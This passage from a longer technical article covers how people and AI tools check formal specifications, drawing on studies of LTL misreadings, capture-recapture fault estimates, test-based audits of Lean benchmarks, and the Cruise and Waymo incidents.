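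"Until" is also difficult. In LTL, the rule "Wait until Crossed" requires the pedestrian to cross eventually, so the car can't satisfy it if the person is only waiting for a bus. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the eleven who thought aloud, missed this requirement in at least one formula. Some people also believed that the car has to stop waiting once the pedestrian has crossed, though the formula lets it stay there for ever. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) present these two misreadings in *Eventually, Understanding* as an example of the misconceptions they now use in teaching.

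Experts make such mistakes too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed 24 people connected with a research symposium on temporal logic. Respondents got 20% of their descriptions and 34% of their formulas wrong. The questions covered both ordinary LTL and a version for finite sequences, and many respondents answered in 15 minutes, so they probably do better in their own work.

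Training makes some difference. In the same series of surveys, students who had only read a textbook on LTL got 66% of their formulas wrong. In another course, students who had attended a lecture answered 92% of a set of LTL questions correctly. The questions and students differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the lecture.

Research on Z, an older specification language based on set theory, had similar results. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter and colleagues found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often didn't reason logically about it. When a formula mentioned real things, the computer scientists relied on what they knew about those things. They also showed "matching bias", a tendency to consider cases relevant because they share words with the rule. For example, a reader checking "if a pedestrian is crossing, the car stops" may look at cars that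 stop, though only a car that keeps moving can break the rule.

In Vinter's studies, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read Z but not interpret it correctly. Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer later reported better results from students in a specification course, who were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. The last score matters for behaviour specifications, where omissions can be more dangerous than what is written.

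### A newer test with programmers

The closest recent study used Python instead of temporal logic. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. Language models had written the assertions for 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

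The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and programming experience did not predict accuracy. The approval bias also appeared, then, in a different language and with a more relevant group of people.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the faulty assertion compares that result with [1, 1] and rejects it. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

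These percentages show how little a single approval is worth. Suppose a specification has 100 rules, of which 80 are right, and a reviewer performs like these programmers:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right rules | 59 | 21 |
| 20 faulty rules | 10 | 10 |

Of the 69 approved rules, 59 (about 85%) are right, compared with the 80% the team could have assumed without any review. Only a third of the rejected rules are faulty, so someone has to check the rejections as well.

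Plain-English comments did not help overall. Comments that left out part of an assertion led to lower accuracy than complete ones, and made people more confident than having no comment. Similarly, if a team gives lawyers a simplified translation of the axioms that omits a condition, the lawyers may understand the rule less well but feel more certain about it.

In a smaller study, ten developers explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged an assertion wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it. Of the twelve answers that relied at least partly on intuition, seven were wrong. This suggests that checking concrete cases is more reliable than trusting a general impression, although the sample is small.

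### What applies to a safety review

The two grid games tested only the easiest part of validation. Winning had an exact definition, so participants never had to work out what anyone needed. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that their task could count as verification, but argue that people who can't check such a simple goal will probably do worse with a goal like "watch out for nearby cyclists".

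That conclusion is reasonable for people who have to work from formulas. But a program could have answered every question in the games by searching for a losing plan. The experiments therefore mainly show that people are bad at this task, which is a good reason to give it to software. They didn't test how well a traffic lawyer judges whether a car should stop for someone beside a crossing.

Most participants were volunteers from the general public with no experience of the task. Real reviewers know more about roads, sensors or law, but a traffic lawyer may be as new to temporal logic as most of the volunteers were, and knowing the law doesn't help them spot a misplaced "until". Lawyers should therefore judge descriptions of the behaviour, and people or programs that can handle the logic should check that the axioms produce that behaviour.

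Reviewers of real specifications also have more at stake than the participants, who earned a few dollars more for right answers. A missed fault in a car can kill someone, which should make reviewers more careful. But about half of the specifications in the first game were invalid, while most rules in a competent team's specification are probably fine. A reviewer who has just approved forty good rules may expect the next one to be good too.

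Better tools might help people who do have to read formulas. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers some evidence for this. People without training in logic used a guided interface to query an agent's behaviour in temporal logic, and they understood the output, though some had trouble with the constraints at first. This doesn't contradict the results from the grid games, because asking whether an agent ever does something is easier than ruling out every way it could fail.

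Siu and colleagues suggest showing example behaviour next to the specification, or asking people which of several specifications is valid so that they can't just approve the one in front of them. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software search for borderline cases and show them to the reviewer. They also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants would do better than experts in logic, because they are used to looking for ways around rules. Nobody has tested these ideas in the two games.

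### Teams and hazard ratings

In the grid games and the study of programmers, everyone judged alone. Safety reviewers usually work in teams, which should help if different people notice different faults. If three reviewers each missed 51% of faulty rules, as those programmers did with faulty assertions, and did so independently, all three would miss 13% of them (0.51³). But 51% is an average, and some faults are harder to spot. Of those who saw the assertion about the two lists, 90% failed to recognise it as wrong. At that rate, three independent reviewers would all miss the fault 73% of the time.

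Discussion could help further, because someone who finds a case that breaks a rule can show it to the others. It could also do harm if a confident colleague persuades that person to dismiss the case, since confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments.

Reviewers also have to rate how serious a hazard is. Under ISO 26262, the automotive safety integrity level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. Two experts can give the same hazard different levels if they make different assumptions about any of these. For a car that fails to stop at a crossing, one may picture a pedestrian who can jump back, and the other a pedestrian with a walking frame.

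Written rating rules may help raters agree. In Greenman and colleagues' 2022 study of LTL, two of the authors classified the mistakes in people's formulas. They reached a kappa of 0.91 after eight rounds of comparing their labels and improving the written instructions. This is a favourable case, since mistakes in formulas are probably easier to classify than hazards on a road.

The rating a group gives a rule affects how thorough its review is. A crossing rule that one group rates low may get only a walkthrough, while another group would have required a full inspection. A group can also agree on a wrong rating.

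### Estimating how many faults remain

The calculation for the fifty scenarios, which estimated what both reviewers had missed from the overlap in what they found, is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that a smaller overlap between inspectors' findings suggests a higher total number of faults.

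Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 60% of the second one's faults, so the 12 on the first list should be about 60% of the total:

total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared faults. With 5 shared faults instead of 6, it would be 24 faults in total, with 7 unfound. With 7, it would be about 17 in total, with 2 unfound. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no capture-recapture method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that estimates from so few inspectors are substantially too low.

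Shared assumptions among reviewers are one reason that estimates of the number of faults are too low, and the error can be large. Suppose a specification has 30 faults, and two reviewers find 12 and 10 of them. If the reviewers are independent, they should have about 12 × 10 / 30 = 4 faults in common. But two reviewers with the same training may have 6 in common, which lowers the estimated total to 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16 different faults, so the team believes that 4 remain when there are actually 14.

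In general, let N be the true number of faults, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that the two reviewers find. If they were independent, they would both find a share p₁p₂. If shared assumptions raise this to p₁p₂ + c, the estimate becomes

N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

which is below N whenever c is positive. In the example, p₁p₂ is 0.133 and c is 0.067, so the formula gives 30 × 0.133 / 0.2 = 20.

The same thing happens if some faults are easier to see than others. Every reviewer is likely to list a missing full stop in a rule, but all of them may overlook a missing exception. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) therefore recommends a method that allows for faults differing in how likely they are to be found.

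Better statistics can't reveal a type of fault that none of the reviewers can notice. They could find all the other faults, agree on every one, and still get an estimate of zero remaining.

Checks that look for different things can cause the opposite error. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes 300 programming problems with formal specifications written by language models. A human reviewer compared the specifications with the problem descriptions, and AI agents separately tried to prove that two versions of each specification agreed. The reviewer found 12 faulty specifications and the proof attempts exposed 5, including 3 that the reviewer also found. The formula gives an estimate of 12 × 5 / 3 = 20 faulty specifications, though the two methods together found only 14.

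The estimate of 20 may be too high. In nine cases, both versions of the specification contained the same mistake, so the proof succeeded and only the human noticed. In one of the two cases that the human missed, the formula looked right, but the computer grouped its symbols differently, so the specification rejected every possible answer. Different methods are therefore worth combining, even though the overlap between the mistakes they find is a poor guide to how many remain.

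Someone has to remove reports that aren't real faults from the reviewers' lists, because two reviewers rarely make the same mistaken report, and reports that don't match raise the estimate. Reviewers also have to hand in their lists before they talk. If they meet first and both submit the same 16 faults, the estimated total is 16 × 16 / 16 = 16, even if they missed some.

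## Tests and automated audits as support for expert review

In the study where ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud, those who decided an assertion was wrong had usually worked through a counterexample. Engineers can look for counterexamples deliberately by testing a specification, much as they would test a program. They don't need a vehicle or any software, because each test only checks whether the specification permits a particular behaviour in a particular situation.

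### Soundness and completeness

A test pairs an input with an output that people have judged correct. For a behaviour specification, the input is a scenario and the output is what the vehicle does. The specification should accept the correct output and reject wrong ones, which testers usually produce by altering the correct output slightly.

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) turns this into two measures. Let T be the set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o, and let S(i, o) mean that the specification accepts o for i.

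- The specification is sound if S(i, o) is true for every test in T.
- Its completeness is the share of altered outputs o′ for which S(i, o′) is false.

An unsound specification forbids something right, and an incomplete one permits something wrong. (Logicians also use both words for properties of proof systems, which is a different matter.)

The three rules about red lights and emergency vehicles show how the measures work:

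| Scenario | Correct behaviour | Altered behaviour | Do the rules reject the altered behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, no emergency vehicle | stops | proceeds, or reverses | yes, both |
| No red light, no emergency vehicle | proceeds | stops, or reverses | no, neither |

The rules accept the correct behaviour in both scenarios, so they are sound with respect to these two tests. They reject two of the four altered behaviours, so their completeness is 0.5. The score is low because the rules let the vehicle stop on an empty road for no reason. If the engineers swap the two actions, the rules are still consistent, but they forbid stopping at a red light and fail the soundness test.

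Both measures depend on which tests are chosen. These two tests don't include the ambulance at the red light, where no behaviour satisfies the rules. Any test of that scenario would reveal the problem, but someone has to think of including it.

Lahiri's main example is GPT-4's specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. Reviewers had rated the specification strong, although it accepts an empty result. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5].

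| Result | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | accepts | accepts |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |

Lahiri's tool gave the original specification a completeness of 0.6. The repair changes one symbol, turning "if an element is in the result, then it is in both lists" into "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists". The reviewers may have assumed that the original also required every element in both lists to be in the result, since anyone who knows the task expects it.

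The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and its scores mostly agreed with the human ratings. It found at least three specifications that permitted wrong results although reviewers had rated them strong. Several others failed the soundness check because the tests contained errors, including expected values that people had copied incorrectly, such as 25 for the cube of 5. A failed test therefore shows only that the specification and the expected answer disagree, and someone has to find out which is wrong.

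The altered outputs need the same care, because some may still be correct. The result [5, 4] has the right elements in a different order, and a good specification should accept it if order doesn't matter. Similarly, a car can often either slow down early or stop at the line, and a specification that permits both shouldn't be scored lower for it. In a later article, Lahiri adds that alterations should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

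*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method in two ways. It adds tests with invalid inputs that the specification should reject, such as an empty list, which has no most frequent element. It also links each test to the requirement it checks, so a failed test about a tie between two elements points to the tie-breaking rule. The expected outputs come from running a reference program, which an AI may have written. If that program is based on a misreading of the task, a specification based on the same misreading will pass the tests.

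*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that tests exposed every defective specification in a study of 110 programs, including some whose programs had passed verification. This result is encouraging, but according to the paper it depends on adequate tests, and nobody can count the defects that both the tests and the people missed.

### How well people judge examples

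Tests let people judge examples instead of formulas, which should be easier. The main evidence is a study reported in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), in which 15 developers judged AI-written code more accurately with the help of examples. The result is narrow, because nine of the participants came from academia and the comparison was with reading program code, not logical formulas.

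Each participant did three short tasks. In each, an AI assistant had written five programs, at most one of them correct, and the participant had to identify the correct one or decide that there was none. The assistant was different each time:

| What participants did before seeing the programs | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Accepted or rejected two proposed test cases | 84% |
| Supplied the expected output for two test inputs | 64% |

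Only the difference between the first two rows was statistically significant. Part of the gain came from the tool, TiCoder, removing any program that contradicted the participant's answers, which left three or four programs to choose from instead of five. This filtering is useful, but it doesn't mean that participants understood the remaining programs better.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, presumably because they looked for a gap inside the list. Their mistake removed the correct program from their choices. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

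This complicates the advice that reviewers should write down what a vehicle ought to do before they learn what the specification prescribes. Writing their answers first prevents a wrong answer in the specification from misleading them, but they may make more mistakes of their own in unusual cases. Having two people write their answers separately would catch some of these mistakes.

TiCoder's way of choosing test cases would also suit a specification review. It ranks cases by how evenly the candidate programs split on them, dividing the number of programs in the smaller group by the number in the larger. Suppose a team has ten candidate versions of the crossing rules. A scenario in which five versions stop the car and five let it drive on scores 5/5 = 1, while one that splits them nine to one scores 1/9. Reviewers would then spend their time on scenarios that divide the versions, such as a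 person waiting for a bus, instead of ones where they mostly agree, such as a person already on the crossing. But if all ten versions share a mistake, no scenario will separate them on that point, so the scores will not reveal it.

### Arm's processor specification

Examples always leave some cases untested. Engineers can cover more cases by checking a detailed specification against general statements about what must never happen, as Alastair Reid did at the chip designer Arm.

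Arm's architecture specification defines how its processors must behave, and people who build chips, compilers and operating systems rely on it. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to make the specification executable, using the same source material as the printed manual. A computer could then run the specification and compare the results with what people expected.

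Arm tested its specification extensively, but Reid explains in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* that such specifications are bad at describing overall properties, particularly what must not happen. Someone who adds a feature can therefore break a basic security property without anybody noticing. The manual stated many of these properties, but only in English. Reid expressed them formally and checked the specification for Arm's microcontrollers against them. *Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) reports twelve bugs, including two security bugs, all of which Arm fixed.

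The English properties worked like the second theory N that a team can write to express its stakeholders' needs. They existed before the check began, so presumably nobody had adjusted them to make the proofs succeed. Arm's engineers could also settle any dispute about what a sentence in the manual meant, because Arm decides what its own processors should do. A carmaker has no such authority over section 26 of the German road traffic regulation.

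In the talk *How can you trust formally verified software?*, Reid (2017) also recommends giving each specification several uses. For instance, if a carmaker used its crossing rules in a traffic simulator as well as in the car, the people running the simulator might notice queues behind cars that never set off again.

### The audit of the CLEVER benchmark

AI agents can now search for faults. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used them to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 short programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. CLEVER is meant to test AI systems, which must write their own specification from the English description and then prove it equivalent to the human one.

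When an agent couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent, Sosso and colleagues had it decide whether one contradicted the description or both were defensible readings of it. The agent had to support its verdict with an argument or a counterexample. The audit used three agents, based on the language models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The final verdicts came from Claude's runs, which the researchers inspected, and the other two agents provided a comparison.

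| Verdict | Problems |
|---|---|
| The human specification is arguably wrong | 80 |
| A definition that the human specification uses is wrong | 1 |
| The human specification and the agent's are different but defensible readings | 13 |
| The agent proved its specification equivalent to the human one | 65 |
| The agent produced no valid specification | 2 |

The people who wrote CLEVER's specifications reviewed the audit's findings and accepted all of them. Their agreement that half of the specifications were wrong is strong evidence that the findings are correct, although they saw the agents' findings before judging. They reviewed only the problems that the audit had flagged, so their agreement is little help in estimating how many faults remain in the other problems.

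Most of the errors were slips in the logic. In 48 of the 80 faulty specifications, the authors had stumbled over some feature of Lean or of logical notation. Fifteen had an "and" where they needed an "if … then". The traffic equivalent would be to write the first of these formulas instead of the second:

PedestrianCrossing ∧ Stop

PedestrianCrossing → Stop

The first requires a pedestrian to be crossing, so a car on an empty road can't satisfy it. Another 12 specifications were missing brackets, and 21 were based on misreadings of the English description.

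The other two agents mostly agreed with Claude. At least one of them judged the human specification to be at fault in 77 of the 81 faulty cases, and together they raised false alarms on only 8 of the 80 sound ones. Five of those eight could reasonably be read in two ways. Sosso and colleagues note that an earlier automated test of the same collection had flagged only 18 problems. In three cases, however, an agent's specification repeated the human error, so the two were provably equivalent even though both were wrong.

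The agents also wrote programs and tried to prove that they met the human specifications. On 34 of the 81 problems with faulty specifications, Claude proved its program correct against the faulty specification. These attempts exposed only about half of the faulty specifications, so comparing specifications directly was the better way to find them.

Even a proof of equivalence can be empty. CLEVER counts two specifications P and Q as equivalent if

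∀f [ (∀x P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x Q(f, x)) ]

which means that every program f that meets P for all inputs x also meets Q for all inputs, and the reverse. If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every f and the formula is true. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. The remedy is to require a program that meets each specification, which is the same idea as a vacuity check.

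The 13 problems with two defensible readings matter most for validation. Descriptions often leave small choices open. For example, one requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't say whether a program should accept a single-digit month. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every admissible reading of the 105 problems it hadn't matched in the previous run. Claude produced 290 specifications, but only 15 were equivalent to the human ones.

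An agent can therefore list readings, but the English may not contain the information needed to choose among them. The agents also disagreed about which readings were defensible and which were errors. All three reported a second reading in only 8 of the 13 cases. Traffic law has many vague terms, so it would presumably produce far more of these cases.

In the audit, a typical attempt by Claude cost about $0.25 for writing and $1.17 for proving, so a team could afford to repeat such a check after every change to its rules. But CLEVER's problems are single functions, and an audit of a whole behaviour specification would be harder.

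### False alarms and certified errors

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of mathematical problems written in Lean, first with ordinary checking programs and then with language models. Their audit had a much higher rate of false alarms.

The checking programs reported 4,833 possible defects in about 10,300 problems. Of these defects, 398 came with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy. The totals include some problems several times because the researchers checked 13 versions of the five collections. Half of the proven defects were of one kind in one collection, which had declared statements as axioms, so a system could "prove" a statement by citing it.

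Many of the other warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic. Lean defines 1 / 0 as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose an engineer subtracts a car's stopping distance from its distance to a crossing, with both recorded as natural numbers of metres. If the car needs 25 metres and has 20, the result is 0, as though it could just stop in time. A program can flag the subtraction, but it takes more context to know whether the second number can be larger than the first.

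Ordinary programs also can't check whether a formula matches its English description, so the researchers used language models. They tested the models on 92 problems whose errors were already known. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. At these rates, a collection with 100 real errors would produce about 379 alarms, 288 of them false.

In a safety review, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed fault, so such a screen may still be worthwhile. But people who have to dismiss three alarms out of four may start to dismiss real ones too. The share of correct alarms would probably be even lower for a carefully written specification, because it has fewer errors to find. The agents in the CLEVER audit did much better, perhaps because they were newer, could use Lean and had to argue for their verdicts.

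A faithful translation doesn't help if the original text is wrong. One problem in the audit concerns whole numbers x and y for which

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy

With u = y − 2x, the source gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The source had swapped u and x, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues observe that a better translation into Lean could not fix this. The Lean version also left out the definition of u. Comparing it with the source could reveal that omission but would miss the swap, because both versions contain it. Similarly, comparing a specification with a written requirement could miss an error that an analyst made when recording the requirement after an interview.

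False alarms disappear if a team accepts an objection only when it comes with a proof that a computer can check. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, built this into a collection of 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications. An AI agent that considers a task impossible can submit a proof of one of three things:

- the program supplied with the task violates the specifications;
- no program can satisfy a particular specification;
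- each specification in a group can be satisfied, but no program can satisfy them all.

The rules about red lights and ambulances would be an example of the last kind. While the researchers were preparing the collection, such proofs revealed several errors that manual review had missed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't ensure a specification is complete or has the right meaning. For example, an agent would find no fault in the specification of a lift whose doors open for half a second, because a program can easily satisfy it.

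### Translating formulas back into English

Another kind of audit compares the formula directly with the requirement. As with the GDPR rules, this requires a readable version of the formula, and an editor who knows the law may paraphrase the law instead of the formula. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the work between two language models. The first translates the formal text into English without access to the requirement. The second compares the translation with the requirement and reports any difference.

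In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the formal text keeps everything from the first element to the second-to-last. The translation describes a list without its last element, and the second model flags that the wrong element was removed.

The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts. They made the faulty pairs by altering correct ones, for example by changing a number or negating a statement. About a third of the pairs had formal texts that the researchers had reworded without changing the meaning, so a model couldn't score well just by noticing that someone had edited the text. The table gives the average of two percentages, the share of correct pairs that the method accepted and the share of faulty pairs that it rejected, for four formal languages:

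| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

On the Dafny pairs, claimcheck missed about 5% of the faulty texts and wrongly rejected about 8% of the correct ones. On Lean, it missed about 12% and wrongly rejected about 13%. When the translating model could see the requirement, the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty texts. This supports the worry about the editor, at least for language models, and suggests that a human translator shouldn't see the law first either.

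These figures may not hold for a traffic specification, because the researchers planted the errors and the texts were short. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the faulty statements were the opposite of the correct ones, which is easy to notice. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that used AI-written statements with errors labelled by hand. In that comparison, translating back scored 0.65 on a combined measure of accuracy, while showing one model both texts scored 0.85.

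The advantage also shrank as the comparing model improved. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest one tested, already scored between 91 and 95 when it saw both texts. With the extra list, it did about as well in one step as in two. The translation may still help a human reviewer who can't read the formula.

A tool like this, applied to the crossing rules, could report that section 26 protects people who "recognisably" want to cross, while the rule mentions only people near the crossing. That finding would be useful to a lawyer, who would still have to decide whether the rule is a fair reading of the law.

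### The statement of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows how little people may need to check when a statement is exact. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

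A computer can check every step of such a proof, but people still have to confirm that it proves the theorem they meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that someone can easily write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it states something else, and can also redefine the natural numbers so that a different statement looks like a famous theorem. If a theorem isn't already stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, an expert must confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim.

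The Riemann hypothesis was already there. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe writing a formal statement of it for Mathlib, and the library's maintainers have checked the translation. In ordinary notation, the hypothesis is short:

∀s [ ζ(s) = 0 ∧ s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} → Re(s) = ½ ]

In words, if ζ(s) is zero and s is not a negative even number, then the real part of s is one half. A mathematician can check this line and the definition of ζ without reading the proof. Loeffler and Stoll published their work more than a year before Alpöge released the proof, so checkers could compare the proof's final theorem with a statement that nobody had adapted to suit the proof.

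Exact statements can still be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an AI system that solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof. Mathematicians could then compare the two versions, though, and agree on which one Erdős had meant.

The needs at a pedestrian crossing don't have an agreed version of this kind. Section 26 requires drivers to approach at "moderate speed". If a team writes 25 km/h into its axioms, a computer can prove that the car never goes faster, and an AI agent can report that the number isn't in the law. Software could also search for the scenarios where the choice between 20 and 30 km/h matters most, such as a wet road outside a school. Traffic lawyers, regulators and the people who use that crossing would still have to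 decide which speed is moderate there.

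## Checking the specification against experience after release

When lawyers and residents settle on a moderate speed for one crossing, they have in mind conditions such as rain or the end of the school day, but probably not a burst water main. Experts can judge only the scenarios somebody gives them, and nobody can list everything that happens on a public road, so even a careful review leaves some faults for the public to encounter.

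### How much a review can cover

Suppose a team describes crossing scenarios with 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road is wet and whether an ambulance is behind the car. This gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A panel that spent one minute on each, working day and night, would need about two years. Some combinations are impossible and many differ only in ways that don't matter, but someone has to identify them.

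Eight well-chosen scenarios can include all four combinations of every pair of the twenty listed conditions, so at least one scenario will have both the red light and the ambulance. They can still miss a conflict that needs three conditions, and they don't cover a condition that nobody listed.

The team could instead draw 60 scenarios at random from the traffic the car will meet. If a share p of all scenarios is faulty, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.049. So if the reviewers find no fault in the 60 scenarios, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 5%.

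For larger samples the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so showing that the fault rate is below one in a million takes about three million scenarios without a fault. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see and that the sample resembles the traffic after release, so a limit calculated from dry days in Phoenix may not hold for wet nights in San Francisco.

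### Monitoring the assumptions

Salem and colleagues point out that developers can never fully define the operating conditions in advance, so they have to make assumptions about them. If the team has written these domain assumptions down, it can check them after release. For the crossing rules, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | What to measure | Reason to revise the rules |
|---|---|---|
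| People near a crossing want to cross | How many people cross after the car stops for them | Most stay on the pavement |
| Cautious cars don't change how people walk | How closely people step out in front of automated cars | The gap shrinks from month to month |
| The car can see the lines or the sign | Known crossings that the car failed to detect | Resurfaced streets go without lines for weeks |

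Fixing the thresholds before release makes sense because a company with cars on the road has a motive to explain away bad numbers.

To check the specification after release, the team needs police reports, complaints and recordings from other sources as well as the car's own records. If the car's software misses a pedestrian, its log won't show the mistake. Outside reports matter even more for assumptions that nobody wrote down, which come to light only when something goes wrong.

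ISO 21448 requires developers to set up a monitoring process before release and keep it running during operation. They must look for hazards they didn't identify earlier and for changes in the surroundings, such as new traffic rules, that could undermine their safety argument. If they find a problem, they must assess the risk and, where necessary, change the system or restrict its use. According to *What's Really Different with AI?*, evidence that a wrong development decision led developers to underestimate the risk must trigger a re-evaluation and an update. The paper adds that a good safety culture requires this process to be able to ground the fleet in severe cases.

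When experience refutes an assumption, the team returns to the specification. If most people near crossings turn out to be waiting for buses, the engineers find every rule that depends on the assumption, revise those rules and run the consistency check again. They then replay the old scenarios along with the new one, because a repair for one scenario can cause the wrong behaviour in another, as the repaired crossing rules did for people waiting at bus stops. Experts review any behaviour that has changed.

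### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

The main public accounts are the recall report that Cruise filed in November 2023 and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise published the analysis in January 2024 with the findings of a law firm it had hired to investigate.

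Both accounts describe a perception error. The software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs stayed in a side camera's view throughout, and that the software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

By contrast, Cruise had designed the car to pull over. Its cars often left the traffic lane after a collision, depending on the type and apparent severity of the impact. This is reasonable after a scrape, since a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise wrote that, for the collision that really happened, the car should have stayed where it was.

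The perception error therefore triggered the wrong response, but the specification also deserves scrutiny. In simplified form, the car followed the first of these rules, and a more cautious specification would contain the second:

side collision detected → pull over

collision detected ∧ ¬(area under the car confirmed clear) → stay still

The first rule is safe only under the domain assumption that nobody is under the car whenever the software detects a side collision. The braking logic in the Warsaw landing depended on its sensors in a similar way. Under the second rule, the car would have stayed still despite the same perception error, unless the software also wrongly confirmed that the area was clear. However, cars would block lanes more often after minor scrapes, so people would have to weigh that against the risk of dragging someone.

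The public accounts don't show whether Cruise's engineers had considered the case of a person under the car and relied on the classification, or had not thought of it. Calling the crash only a perception failure or only a specification insufficiency would be too simple.

Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 10 million miles. Ordinary test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem. A hazard analysis that covered what could be under a car after a collision might have revealed it with much less effort.

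The crash also exposed a weakness in reporting. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, left out the dragging. A regulator can't require a better response to collisions if the company doesn't report what the car did after the impact. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

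Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has recalled its software several times since late 2025. The recall reports give the company's own account of what went wrong, sometimes in some detail. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", including school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and made the car drive on. The feature existed before the software release dated 20 August 2025, but the problem appeared only after that release changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour.

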